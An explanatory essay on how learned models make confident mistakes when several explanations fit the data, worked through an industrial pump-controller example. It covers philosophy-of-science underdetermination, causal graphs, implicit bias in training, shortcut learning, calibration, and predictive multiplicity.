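# Confident mistakes by learned models when the data fit several explanations

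## What does it mean for data to fit several explanations?

Underdetermination, a term from the philosophy of science, means that the available evidence does not settle which of several explanations is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* begins with the example of someone who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The buyer cannot have bought six oranges, but may have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples. For a computer program that learns from examples, an explanation is a rule or model that assigns probabilities to the data and to the results of actions. The program is in the same position as someone reading the shopping bill when two explanations fit its examples equally well. The choice between them hardly matters in cases like those examples, but it matters when the program has to act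 in a case where the explanations disagree.

Suppose a controller decides each shift whether to run an industrial pump. Its records cover 220 shifts. On 20 of them a warning light was on and the pump vibrated, and the pump failed on 19 of those 20. On the other 200 there was neither light nor vibration, and the pump failed twice. Because the light and the vibration always occurred together, two rules fit the records equally well. The light rule is that the pump fails when the light is on, and the vibration rule is that it fails when it vibrates. If the pump then vibrates one morning with the light off, the vibration rule predicts a failure and the light rule does not.

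Running the pump earns 10 if the pump holds and loses 100 if it fails. Stopping it earns nothing. The controller can also pay 2 for an inspection that reveals which rule is right, then run or stop the pump accordingly. To keep the arithmetic simple, the table treats each rule's prediction as certain and ignores the few exceptions in the records.

| Action | If the light rule is right (the pump holds) | If the vibration rule is right (the pump fails) |
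|---|---|---|
| Run | +10 | −100 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 |
| Inspect, then run or stop | +8 | −2 |

A controller that has learned only the light rule will compute +10 for running and 0 for stopping, so it will run the pump. Its track record doesn't show the problem, because the light rule and the vibration rule have performed equally well on every shift so far.

### Rival theories in science

The French physicist Pierre Duhem gave the problem its classic treatment in 1906. In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, he argues that a physicist never tests a hypothesis on its own, because deriving a prediction from it requires many other assumptions, including theories of how the instruments work. Newton took light to be a stream of particles, and his optics implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault found by experiment that it travels more slowly in water, and most physicists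 concluded that the particle hypothesis had been refuted. Duhem thought this was rash, because the experiment had shown that something in Newton's whole system was wrong but not which part. He compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to infer where an illness is from its effects on the whole body, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take the watch apart.

When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory, guessed that there was an unseen planet, and found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, some astronomers proposed another unseen planet, which they named Vulcan. Vulcan did not exist, and Einstein's theory of general relativity later explained Mercury's orbit. Someone committed to the light rule could defend it in the same way if the pump failed with the light off, by supposing that the bulb had burnt out.

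Another of Duhem's arguments bears more directly on the pump. Even if an experiment refuted the particle theory outright, it would not prove the wave theory, because physicists can never be sure they have thought of everything light might be. The encyclopedia calls doubt about which assumption to blame "holist" underdetermination. It calls doubt between rival theories that fit the same evidence "contrastive" underdetermination, which is the kind the controller faces.

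Duhem had confined the holist argument to physics. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended it in *Two dogmas of empiricism* (1951) to everything people believe, including mathematics and logic. He described these beliefs as a single fabric that touches experience only at its edges. When an observation conflicts with the fabric, people can revise any of many beliefs to remove the conflict. "Any statement can be held true come what may", he wrote, given drastic enough changes elsewhere. Someone determined to believe that there are brick houses on Elm Street could dismiss contrary observations as hallucinations. Quine did not recommend this. He thought that people choose among possible revisions by favoring simplicity and changing their other beliefs as little as they can, and that these grounds are pragmatic.

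Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) contains a compact example of the contrastive problem. A thing is "grue" if it is examined before some chosen future date and is green, or if it is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The same observations therefore seem to support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", which make conflicting predictions about the first emerald dug up after that date. We can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, since a person who had grown up with "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" would need a date to define "green". Goodman's solution was to prefer words with a long history of use in successful predictions. That may be right for people, but a learning program has no such history unless its designers give it something that plays the same role.

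The encyclopedia illustrates the point with curves, and three data points are enough to show it. The line y = x and the curve y = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) both pass through (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), but at x = 4 the line gives 4 and the curve gives 10. A fourth measurement at x = 4 would eliminate at least one of them, along with infinitely many other curves, but infinitely many more would still pass through all four points.

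For a long time philosophers looked for rival theories that agree about every possible observation. Newton's physics, for instance, makes the same predictions whether the universe as a whole is at rest or moving at a constant speed. Choosing between such theories makes no difference to someone who cares only about observable results. The choice can matter when the theories have agreed only so far, because they may make different predictions about new cases. Stanford (2001), in *Refusing the Devil's Bargain*, urged philosophers to take these rivals seriously. He argues that scientists have repeatedly held a theory that fitted their evidence while a very different theory, which nobody had yet conceived, fitted it too. For example, much of the evidence for Aristotle's mechanics also supported Descartes's, and later Newton's.

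*Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* (2019) disputes Stanford's reading of history. It denies that the past offers evidence of unconceived alternatives in any particular field, but accepts that defenders of current theories still have to show that plausible alternatives are unlikely. The worry is easier to make concrete for learned models. The pump's designers logged a light and a vibration. If hot oil is the real cause of the pump's destruction and nobody logged the temperature, then both rules are wrong, and comparing them won't reveal that.

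### What more data can settle

Sometimes more data resolves the ambiguity. Three shifts with both signals on are too few to tell whether the pump fails on 70% of such shifts or on 95%, but three hundred make the answer fairly clear. However, if the light and the vibration always come on together, even ten thousand more shifts will fit the light rule and the vibration rule equally well. A single shift with vibration alone would come close to deciding between them.

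*Underdetermination in Science* discusses an experiment with the same structure. Researchers put a hungry chimpanzee between two trainers, one facing it and one turned away, and it consistently begged from the trainer who was facing it. The chimpanzee may understand that a trainer has to see it begging, or it may have learned that trainers who face it tend to hand over food. Repeating the trial would not help decide between these explanations, but a trial in which both trainers face the chimpanzee and one is blindfolded might.

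*Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery* (2026) formally distinguishes two cases. In the first, many predictors do about equally well on one task, and a researcher can often reduce their number by choosing a narrower class of models or penalising complicated ones. In the second, several incompatible mechanisms would produce exactly the same measurements, so even infinite data from the same instruments would not tell them apart.

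Causal graphs are the cleanest example. A causal graph is a diagram with arrows running from causes to effects and no loops. Set the warning light aside and suppose that engineers record three things about a large number of pumps: whether the pump vibrates, whether its bearing is worn, and whether it fails. Half the pumps vibrate. Of those that vibrate, 90% have worn bearings, and of those that do not, 10%. Pumps with worn bearings fail 80% of the time and pumps with sound bearings 10% of the time. Here are two accounts of what is going on:

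- vibration → wear → failure: the shaking wears out the bearing, and a worn bearing makes the pump fail;
- vibration ← wear → failure: a worn bearing makes the pump shake, and also makes it fail.

Both explanations reproduce every figure above. In both, half the pumps have worn bearings, 90% of those pumps vibrate, and 90% of the pumps that vibrate have worn bearings. Also, once the state of the bearing is known, vibration doesn't help predict failure in either case. But the explanations predict different results if all the pumps are mounted on rubber so that none of them vibrates. If vibration causes wear, only 10% of bearings will wear out, and the failure rate will fall from 45% to 17%. If wear causes vibration, the failure rate will stay at 45%, because the rubber only hides a symptom.

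Graphs that imply the same pattern of dependence and independence among their variables are "Markov equivalent". *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes* (2025) traces the formal link between such patterns and the shape of a graph to work from 1990 by Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl, among others. As *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) explains, the two graphs above are Markov equivalent to a third, in which failure causes wear and wear causes vibration. A graph in which both arrows point *into* wear implies a different pattern, which an analyst can detect from observation alone. Engineers can also rule out the third graph because the failure comes last, but that step relies on their knowledge of pumps, not on the table of frequencies.

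Even causal graphs that can be told apart in principle may not be distinguishable with the available data. *Distinguishability of causal structures under latent confounding and selection* (2025) points out that if none of the recorded variables depends on any other, every causal structure could have produced the data. To rule any out, the analyst must again add an assumption, in this case that a real causal link would have left some visible dependence.

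This matters for a system that acts, because acting changes the process that generated the records. Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner (2025) use aspirin as an example in *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference*. In their model, people with worse headaches take more aspirin, and worse headaches last longer. Headaches therefore last longer among people who take more aspirin, and this can happen even when aspirin shortens every headache it treats. A program that learned to predict the length of a headache from the dose would predict well, but if it chose doses by the same correlation, it would withhold the medicine. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that ordinary probability theory can handle such questions without special causal notation, provided that the modeller writes down how the world after the intervention relates to the observed world. This still requires assumptions,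 but readers can inspect them.

### Equal fit and equal credibility

Many philosophers think the topic has been oversold. Laudan (1990), in *Demystifying Underdetermination*, accepts that for any finite body of evidence there are indefinitely many conflicting theories that entail it. He regards this as a modest point about deductive logic, which does not show that any of those theories is as well supported as the best one, let alone that they all are. He also argues that Quine's claim that any statement can be held true "come what may" is a truism about human folly if it means only that people are able to do this, and that Quine gave no good argument that doing so is always rational.

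Worrall (2009), in *Underdetermination, realism and empirical equivalence*, argues that one can always construct a rival theory that fits the existing data, but there is no reason to think that the data support the rival as well as the original. Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued in 1991 that a theory may also gain credibility from outside the data in question, by following from a broader theory that has succeeded elsewhere.

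This seems right, as we can see from the pump example. Engineers know that heavy vibration damages machinery and that a warning light only indicates it, so the vibration rule is far more credible even though both rules fit the records equally well. Quine could reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that the principles people use to rank theories are themselves beliefs within the fabric and can be revised like the rest. Whether that reply saves his position is a hard question.

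The controller's problem remains however that question is answered. Even if Laudan is entirely right, the engineer's knowledge is missing from the 220 shifts, so a program that learns only from those shifts lacks it. Philip Kitcher challenged the pessimists to produce an actual rival before asking anyone to give up a theory, but that challenge is met here, because a rival exists and can be stated in one line. Even the most credible explanation available may not be credible enough to justify risking 100 to gain 10.

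### The pump in probabilities

Bayes' rule gives us numbers for judging whether an explanation is credible enough. We start by giving each explanation a weight, called its prior. We then multiply each prior by the probability of the observed data under that explanation, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. The new weights are called the posterior.

Suppose each rule gives failure a probability of 95% when its own signal is on and 1% when it is off. The light rule and the vibration rule assigned the same probability to what happened on every shift in the log, so each record multiplies both rules' weights by the same number, and rescaling returns the weights to their previous values. If a designer gives the light rule a starting weight of 50% or 90%, it will still have that weight whether the log covers 220 such shifts or 220,000.

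Suppose we add one shift on which the pump vibrates, the light stays off, and the pump fails. This outcome had a probability of 0.95 under the vibration rule and 0.01 under the light rule. If the rules start with equal weights, the products are 0.475 and 0.005, so the vibration rule ends up with 99% of the weight. If it starts with only 10%, it still ends up with about 91%. This one record separates the rules, which 220,000 records on which they agree could not do.

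Before that record arrives, a designer who gives the light rule a 90% probability can use the payoff table to decide. Running the pump has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, while stopping it has a payoff of 0. The controller should therefore stop the pump, even though it would probably hold.

There are two kinds of uncertainty in this example. One is chance, as far as the records show: one pump in twenty survived with both signals on, and knowing which rule is right would not remove that uncertainty. The other is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of evidence about which explanation is right, and an inspection removes it. A 50% probability of failure might describe a well-understood pump that fails half the time, or it might combine two rules that confidently predict opposite outcomes. An inspection is worth paying for only in the second case. *Unique Rashomon Sets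 for Robust Active Learning* (2025) makes a similar division, between the risk within a model and the ambiguity over which model to use, and finds that many machine-learning methods have become very good at reducing the risk but often fail to account fully for the ambiguity.

The usual safeguard in machine learning is held-out testing, in which engineers train a model on part of the data and score it on the rest. For the pump, they might hold back 44 shifts, four with both signals on and 40 with neither. This is a good way to catch a model that has memorised its examples, but it cannot distinguish the light rule from the vibration rule, because both make the same predictions on all 44 shifts.

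The difference between the two rules shows up under distribution shift, when the cases a model handles in use differ from those on which people trained and tested it. A dead bulb would be enough to cause such a shift, because the pump could then vibrate without the light coming on. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes such changes in the data from the existence of several equally good models on data that do not change. An accident at the pump requires both, because the rules gave different answers for vibration without light from the beginning, but this did no harm until a shift produced such a case.

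Engineers might also check the controller's calibration, which is how closely its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the cases to which it gives an 80% probability turn out true. Both rules are perfectly calibrated on the log. Of the 20 shifts they gave a 95% probability of failure, 19 ended in failure, and of the 200 shifts they gave a 1% probability, two did. This calibration holds for the mix of cases in the log but may not hold for kinds of cases outside it.

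Suppose training has led the controller to settle on the light rule alone. On the morning when the pump vibrates and the light is off, it gives the pump a 99% probability of holding. The log doesn't support so high a figure, because the vibration rule fits the log equally well and gives a probability of 5%. If the pump fails, the controller has made an overconfident error, meaning a wrong prediction to which it gave a higher probability than the evidence supports. Counting the rare exceptions, the controller values running the pump at 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = +8.9. If the vibration rule is right, the correct value is 0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 100 = −94.5.

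## Why does training settle on one explanation with confidence?

Engineers usually train a predictive model by maximum likelihood, which means adjusting it to give the records the highest possible probability. The light rule and the vibration rule give the pump's log the same probability, L. A model that puts weight a on the light rule and 1 − a on the vibration rule gives the log a probability of aL + (1 − a)L, which equals L whatever a is. A model that puts all its weight on either rule therefore scores exactly as well as one that splits its weight evenly.

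Reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward, has the same gap. A policy that stops the pump when the light is on earns as much reward on the logged shifts as one that stops it when the pump vibrates, and so does a policy that picks one of these two rules at random each morning. *Unified Trajectory Matching Policy Optimization* (2026), which concerns image generators and robots, makes the general point that when several courses of action earn the same maximal reward, expected reward is the same whether a policy puts all the probability on one or spreads it over them.

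In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* (2024), Yoshua Bengio begins an argument about safety by saying that maximum likelihood and reinforcement learning are likely to pick one explanation implicitly and ignore most of the others, "because nothing in their training objective demands otherwise". Since even infinite observational data can fit several causal models, he expects the chosen one to be wrong in many cases, and the learned model to be sometimes confidently wrong about something important. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) repeats the argument in its case for a "Scientist AI", a system that would explain the world without acting in it. The paper describes two equally good explanations, only one of which predicts that an action is harmful. Under the standard objectives, a learner is "just as well off" placing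 all its belief in either. The paper adds that some variants of these objectives reward spreading probability, which pushes a learner to cover the alternatives.

This explains why training can settle on one explanation, but not why it does, because an even mixture of explanations would satisfy the objective equally well. To understand that, we have to look at how training proceeds.

### The larger signal wins

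Logistic regression is about the simplest model that can show the effect. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products to get a score s, and turns the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−s). A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and large positive or negative scores mean near-certainty.

Suppose the engineers code vibration as +1 when present and −1 when absent, and the light as +2 when on and −2 when off. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose also that a new log has as many shifts with both signals on as with both off, and that one outcome in 1,000 goes against the signals. The model has no intercept (a constant added to the score).

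The model fits the data best when it assigns failure a probability of 99.9% with both signals on, which requires a score of ln 999, or about 6.9. The score is v + 2w, where v is the weight for vibration and w is the weight for the light, so infinitely many pairs of weights give 6.9.

| Weights (vibration, light) | Score, both signals on | Score, vibration alone | Probability of failure, vibration alone |
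|---|---|---|---|
| 6.91, 0 | 6.9 | +6.9 | 99.9% |
| 3.45, 1.73 | 6.9 | 0 | 50% |
| 1.38, 2.76 | 6.9 | −4.1 | 1.6% |
| 0, 3.45 | 6.9 | −6.9 | 0.1% |

Gradient descent, the standard training method, ends at the third row. It starts with both weights at zero and repeatedly moves them in the direction that improves the fit fastest. Each record changes the weights in proportion to its inputs, which are either (1, 2) or (−1, −2). Every step therefore changes the light's weight by twice as much as the vibration's, so the weights can be written as c for vibration and 2c for the light. With both signals on, the score is c + 4c = 5c. This equals 6.9, so c is about 1.38. With vibration alone, the score is c − 4c = −3c, or about −4.1.

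The controller now calculates the expected value of running the pump as 0.984 × 10 − 0.016 × 100, or about +8.2, so it runs the pump. Nothing in the records gave a reason to rely on the light over the vibration. The model relied more on the light because the engineers had coded it with larger numbers, which made its weight grow faster and then multiplied that weight by more. Had they coded vibration as ±2 and the light as ±1, the same training on the same shifts would have given a 98.4% probability of failure. Equal codes would have given 50%, which is a sensible answer, but only because the units happened to match.

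The one exception in 1,000 keeps the weights finite. Without it, larger weights would always fit slightly better, so they would grow for as long as training went on. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that, when a straight boundary can separate the two kinds of record perfectly, gradient descent on the logistic loss, with suitable step sizes, tends towards the boundary that leaves the widest gap to the nearest records (*The Mathematics of AI Winters*, 2026). For the pump, that still means weights in the proportion (1, 2). As they grow, the score for vibration alone falls without limit, so longer training on the same records makes the model ever more certain about a case they don't cover.

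### How training breaks ties

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls preferences of this kind "implicit regularization". They come from the training algorithm, the starting point and the way the model represents its inputs, without any penalty added to the objective. The text proves a basic case for least-squares fitting, which minimises squared errors. If many solutions have zero error, gradient descent that starts with all weights at zero and takes vanishingly small steps finds the one with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). The pump model follows the same pattern, with a norm of 3.1 for the third row against 6.9, 3.9 and 3.5 for the others.

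The rule is less simple for neural networks. Many use ReLU units, which leave positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) works out which solution training reaches in networks of one or two such units when the data have enough dimensions. That solution depends on a subset of the data that training itself selects, which doesn't happen in linear models.

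Training could favor the light at first even if it sometimes disagreed with the vibration. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) studies a linear model with a core feature that always matches the label and a spurious feature that matches it with probability α. It finds that the spurious feature dominates learning when its strength times (2α − 1) exceeds the core feature's strength. Those two quantities are also the relative sizes of the weights after the first step from zero. If the light had strength 2 and the vibration had strength 1, the light's weight would start ahead by 1.2 to 1 even if the light were right on only 80% of shifts. In a linear model this early lead need not last, because Soudry's theorem implies that long training would end with all the weight on vibration. The shifts on which the signals disagreed would cause that change,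 but the pump's log has no such shifts.

Deep networks can rely on an easy feature even when a harder one is more predictive. In an experiment in *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), a five-layer network used an easy feature with a predictivity of 0.8 over a harder one with 0.9. Researchers call the tendency of training to find simple functions "simplicity bias". *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) credits Geirhos and colleagues (2020) with the term "shortcut learning", which means that a network uses surface regularities instead of the structure its designers intended.

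*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a starker test that Shah and colleagues built in the same year. They joined pairs of pictures so that a handwritten 0 always came with a car and a handwritten 1 with a truck. Either half was enough to classify the pair, but their networks used only the digit. Replacing the vehicle did not change the networks' predictions, and neither larger networks nor ensembles fixed the problem. *From the Loss Landscape* also examines the strongest components of networks on this task and finds that they do generally pick up the vehicles, so Shah's result was probably less universal than it first looked.

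In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues distinguish a feature's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, or how easily a network can extract it. Among other methods, they made a feature more available by multiplying it by a constant. When two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. With a large enough difference in scale, networks favored the more available feature even when it was less predictive, and deeper networks did so more strongly. Making an object bigger in a picture had the same effect.

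Linear models showed little of this bias. Unlike in the pump example, the two features in those experiments also varied separately, so the data contained evidence about each that a linear model could use. Deep networks had the same evidence and still relied on the shortcut, which is more worrying. Some of this tendency may exist before training. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) summarises work in which networks with random weights already showed simplicity bias, apparently because of their ReLU units.

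The training method also affects which explanation a network settles on. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) added a bright pixel to each picture of a handwritten digit, at a position that depended on the digit, so both the shape and the pixel identified the digit. They then moved the pixel to the position for a different digit. A network trained by stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from a small batch of examples, mostly followed the shape, while one trained on the same pictures with Muon, a newer and faster method, mostly followed the pixel. Gradient descent learns strong features before weak ones, whereas Muon learns them all at about the same rate. When the researchers made the pixel brighter, it became the strong feature, and the network trained with Muon then followed the shape more than the one trained by gradient descent did.

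### Early leads in reinforcement learning

When several strategies succeed, reinforcement learning tends to increase the lead of whichever is already most probable. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse an idealised policy that chooses among outcomes. Let p be an outcome's probability and A its advantage, meaning its reward minus the policy's average reward. The log of the ratio of outcome 1's probability to outcome 2's changes at the rate p₁A₁ − p₂A₂.

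Suppose two strategies both earn a reward of 1, and the policy uses the first 30% of the time and the second 20%. The other 50% of the time, it fails and earns nothing. The average reward is 0.5, so each strategy has an advantage of 0.5. The first strategy's lead therefore grows at a rate of 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.05, even though both strategies earn the same reward.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that the expected-reward objective makes collapse onto a few outcomes inevitable. I think their formula supports a weaker claim. If every outcome earned the same reward, all advantages would be zero and the ratio would not change, and in the example the drift slows as failures become rare. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) attribute collapse to the dynamics of training and argue that rewards for correctness do not by themselves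 favor concentration. Their account fits better with an objective that does not favor any one of several equally rewarded outcomes.

They also measured the effect in language models, using problems with many correct answers and a program that identifies which answer a model has found. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with three reinforcement-learning methods on five kinds of problem, and the variety of its correct answers fell in 14 of the 15 combinations. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 programming test problems in more than one way. After training with one of the methods, that number fell to as few as 22.

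d'Aliberti and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol only as a finished model. It gave 1,024 correct answers out of 1,024 on a set of graph-coloring problems, but two correct answers to the same problem were identical 95.1% of the time. Without a measurement from before its training, this result can't show that reinforcement learning caused the repetition. Repeating one valid coloring does no harm, but favoring one strategy can be harmful when strategies that earned the same reward in training have different results later, as the two pump policies would. This concentration does not seem necessary for accuracy, however. When the researchers stored one example of each correct solution and had a model rehearse them all equally, both accuracy and variety rose.

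### Confidence far from the data

A model can also receive inputs far from anything in its training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that ReLU networks become almost completely confident on such inputs. A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every class's score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. An input moving outwards from the origin in a straight line eventually stays in a single region, where each score changes at a constant rate. If one score rises faster than the rest, its lead grows without limit and the probability of that class approaches 100%.

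The pump model also behaves this way. If a faulty sensor system tripled both readings on the morning with vibration alone, the score would go from −4.1 to −12.4, and the predicted probability of failure would drop from 1.6% to about four in a million, even though the tripling adds no information about the pump.

The theorem covers networks whose scores are piecewise linear. It requires that no two classes have identical linear parts in a region, which Hein and colleagues think almost any normally trained network satisfies. It holds for almost every direction in which an input can grow. Most importantly, the inputs must be able to grow without bound. Pixel values usually lie between 0 and 1, so the theorem does not directly apply to images, although networks can be overconfident about strange images too.

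This result also applies to only one family of models. Hein and colleagues prove that radial basis function networks, whose units respond to how close an input is to stored examples, do the opposite and give every class nearly the same probability far from the data. When training ReLU networks on images, they added noise images and penalised confidence on them. This greatly reduced confidence on noise and on images from unrelated tasks, while test error stayed about the same.

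### Why rescaling the scores does not help

The most common fix for an overconfident classifier is temperature scaling, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) popularised. It divides all of a model's scores by one constant, T. Engineers usually choose the T that makes the resulting probabilities best fit a fresh set of labelled records (Mattei and Loureiro, *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, 2026).

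For the pump, fresh records of the familiar kind already fit best at T = 1, so the method changes nothing. If those records contained no exceptions, the method would make the problem worse by raising the model's confidence. Mattei and Loureiro show that when a model classifies every calibration record correctly, the fit keeps improving as T falls towards zero, the limit at which the model is totally confident.

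An engineer could set a larger T by hand. Stopping the pump is the better choice when the probability of failure exceeds 1 in 11, or 9.1%. Raising the probability from 1.6% to that level requires a T of 1.8, but the model would then predict about 21 exceptions in 1,000 familiar shifts, where the log has one. No value of T can raise the probability of failure above 50%, because dividing a negative score by a positive number leaves it negative. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only linear rescaling of scores that always preserves the model's top prediction.

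A score of −4.1 contains no information about the vibration rule. It could come from thousands of shifts with vibration alone, nearly all of them uneventful, or from a tie that the units broke. Temperature scaling treats both cases the same way. It also doesn't fix overconfidence far from the data, because for any fixed T, a more extreme input restores the confidence.

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and Dillon, 2019) compared many methods under distribution shift and found that adjusting probabilities after training falls short. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tests models that interpret satellite images, temperature scaling improved calibration on clear images but not on cloudy ones. For one group of models, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 afterward.

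The choice of calibration records can improve calibration under shift. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks. For single models, adding a few images unrelated to the task to the calibration set improved calibration under shift the most. However, improving calibration under shift often worsened it on familiar images, much as setting the pump's T to 1.8 did.

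### Why the choice is often right

Training does not choose at random among the explanations that fit the data. If it did, Bengio's expectation that the chosen explanation will probably be wrong would be reasonable. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, describe a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels of a standard set of images with random ones. The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly. With the true labels, the same kinds of network fitted the training images and also classified new ones well. Networks that flexible could have fitted the true labels in countless ways that fail on new images, but training avoided those. No learner can generalise without some preference among the explanations that fit.

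Many theorists say that the preference works because it favors simple functions. Sterkenburg and colleagues think this leaves a gap. Classical learning theory proves that a restricted class of models will perform about as well on new cases as on the training data, provided that both come from the same source, but they know of no comparable theorem about the simplicity of an individual model. How simple a function is also depends on the language used to describe it, as with Goodman's "grue". The pump model's weights are the smallest available only because of how the engineers coded the signals. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss, without endorsing, the ideas that people may collect data in ways that leave simple patterns in them and that the preference may suit some domains and not others.

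Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a way to predict when a preference for simplicity will help. They treat learning as describing the data in as few bits as possible, counting both the bits that describe the rule and the bits that correct its errors. Suppose a reliable rule takes 2,000 more bits to describe than a shortcut but saves 0.1 bits on each example. The shortcut gives the shorter total description up to 20,000 examples, and the reliable rule does after that. In their tests on colored digits, neural networks followed the predicted path from one feature to another.

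More data did not always help. Each picture also carried a watermark that a network could use to identify the picture's source and so improve its guess. The watermarks took long descriptions, so a preference for short descriptions kept networks from using them while data were scarce. With enough data, the improvement in the guesses outweighed the added description length, and a network that uses the watermarks can fail on pictures from a new source.

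Both rules need the same number of bits to encode each shift in the pump's log, so the rule that is shorter to write down gives the shorter total description, however long the log becomes.

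## How often do equally accurate models disagree?

The light rule and the vibration rule are only two of the models that could fit the pump's log. To measure how much such models differ, researchers first choose a class of models, such as small decision trees, and a tolerance ε. If L(h) is the error rate of a model h, and h* is the best model in the class, the near-optimal set contains every model in the class for which L(h) ≤ L(h*) + ε. With a best error rate of 20% and a tolerance of one percentage point, the set contains every model that errs on at most 21% of cases. Many papers call this set the "Rashomon set", after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of the same crime. Researchers use the term "predictive multiplicity" when models in the set make conflicting predictions for the same case.

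Suppose three models predict which of ten pumps will fail, and each is wrong about two of them.

| Pump | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 2 | wrong | right | right |
| 3 | right | wrong | right |
| 4 | right | right | wrong |
| 5 to 10 | right | right | right |

Ambiguity is the share of cases on which at least two models in the set disagree. Here it is 30%, because the models disagree on pumps 2, 3 and 4 out of ten. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if engineers replaced one model with another. Here it is 20%, because any two of the models differ on two pumps. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* traces both measures to work by Marx and colleagues in 2020. Self-consistency is the probability that two models picked at random from the set make the same prediction for a case.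 It is 1 for the seven pumps on which all three models agree and one third for the other three, so the average is 80%. None of these figures shows that all three models are wrong about pump 1.

Accuracy limits disagreement. If two models each err on 20% of yes-or-no cases, they can disagree on at most 40%. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, prove a general version for any number of models, K. Let μ be the average number of models that are wrong about a case, and δ the fractional part of μ. Average self-consistency is then at least

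1 − [μ(K − μ) − δ(1 − δ)] / [K(K − 1)/2].

For the three pump models, μ is 0.6, so they must agree at least 60% of the time. They would agree exactly 60% of the time if their six errors fell on six different pumps. They agree 80% of the time only because they all make the same mistake about pump 1.

The limit applies only to the cases used to measure accuracy. The light rule and the vibration rule never disagree on the pump's log, so their ambiguity there is zero, but they disagree on every shift with vibration alone, so their ambiguity on those shifts is 100%.

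### Same score, different behavior elsewhere

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues showed that equally accurate models often disagree in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. This is a problem when those models behave differently on other data.

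D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with a more familiar kind of failure. Doctors often draw ink marks around skin lesions they judge to be cancerous, and a model trained on such photographs predicts best if it relies on the ink. Any well-trained model would then have the same fault. If the fault comes from underspecification, identically trained models should differ from each other, so D'Amour and colleagues looked for such differences.

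Their simplest example is a simulated epidemic. The standard model divides a population of N people into those who are susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered. The number infected changes at the rate βIS/N − I/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is how long a person stays infectious. Early on, almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. The early data therefore determine β − 1/D, but not β and D separately.

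With a transmission rate β of 1.1 per day and an infectious period D of 1 day, early cases grow at 0.1 per day, as they do with β = 0.15 and D = 20 days. Both pairs therefore fit the early case counts equally well, but the model's equations imply that about 0.4% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair and about 30% with the second. D'Amour and colleagues found similar gaps, with forecast peaks orders of magnitude apart, and the starting value of D in the fitting determined the forecast. They had generated the data from the same model, so the gaps can't have come from fitting the wrong model. Epidemiologists narrow the range of forecasts with outside evidence, such as studies of how long patients carry the virus.

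A second example uses real genetic data. A polygenic risk score predicts a trait by adding up small contributions from many genetic variants. Some variants occur together so often that their effects can barely be distinguished in the data, as with the light and the vibration, so analysts usually keep one variant from each cluster. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores for pressure inside the eye by keeping different variants. The scores were about equally accurate for British participants in the UK Biobank, a large medical database, but varied far more in accuracy for non-British participants. The rank correlation between the scores' accuracy in the two groups was 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. A standard method of choosing the variants did slightly better than random choice for British participants and no better for the others.

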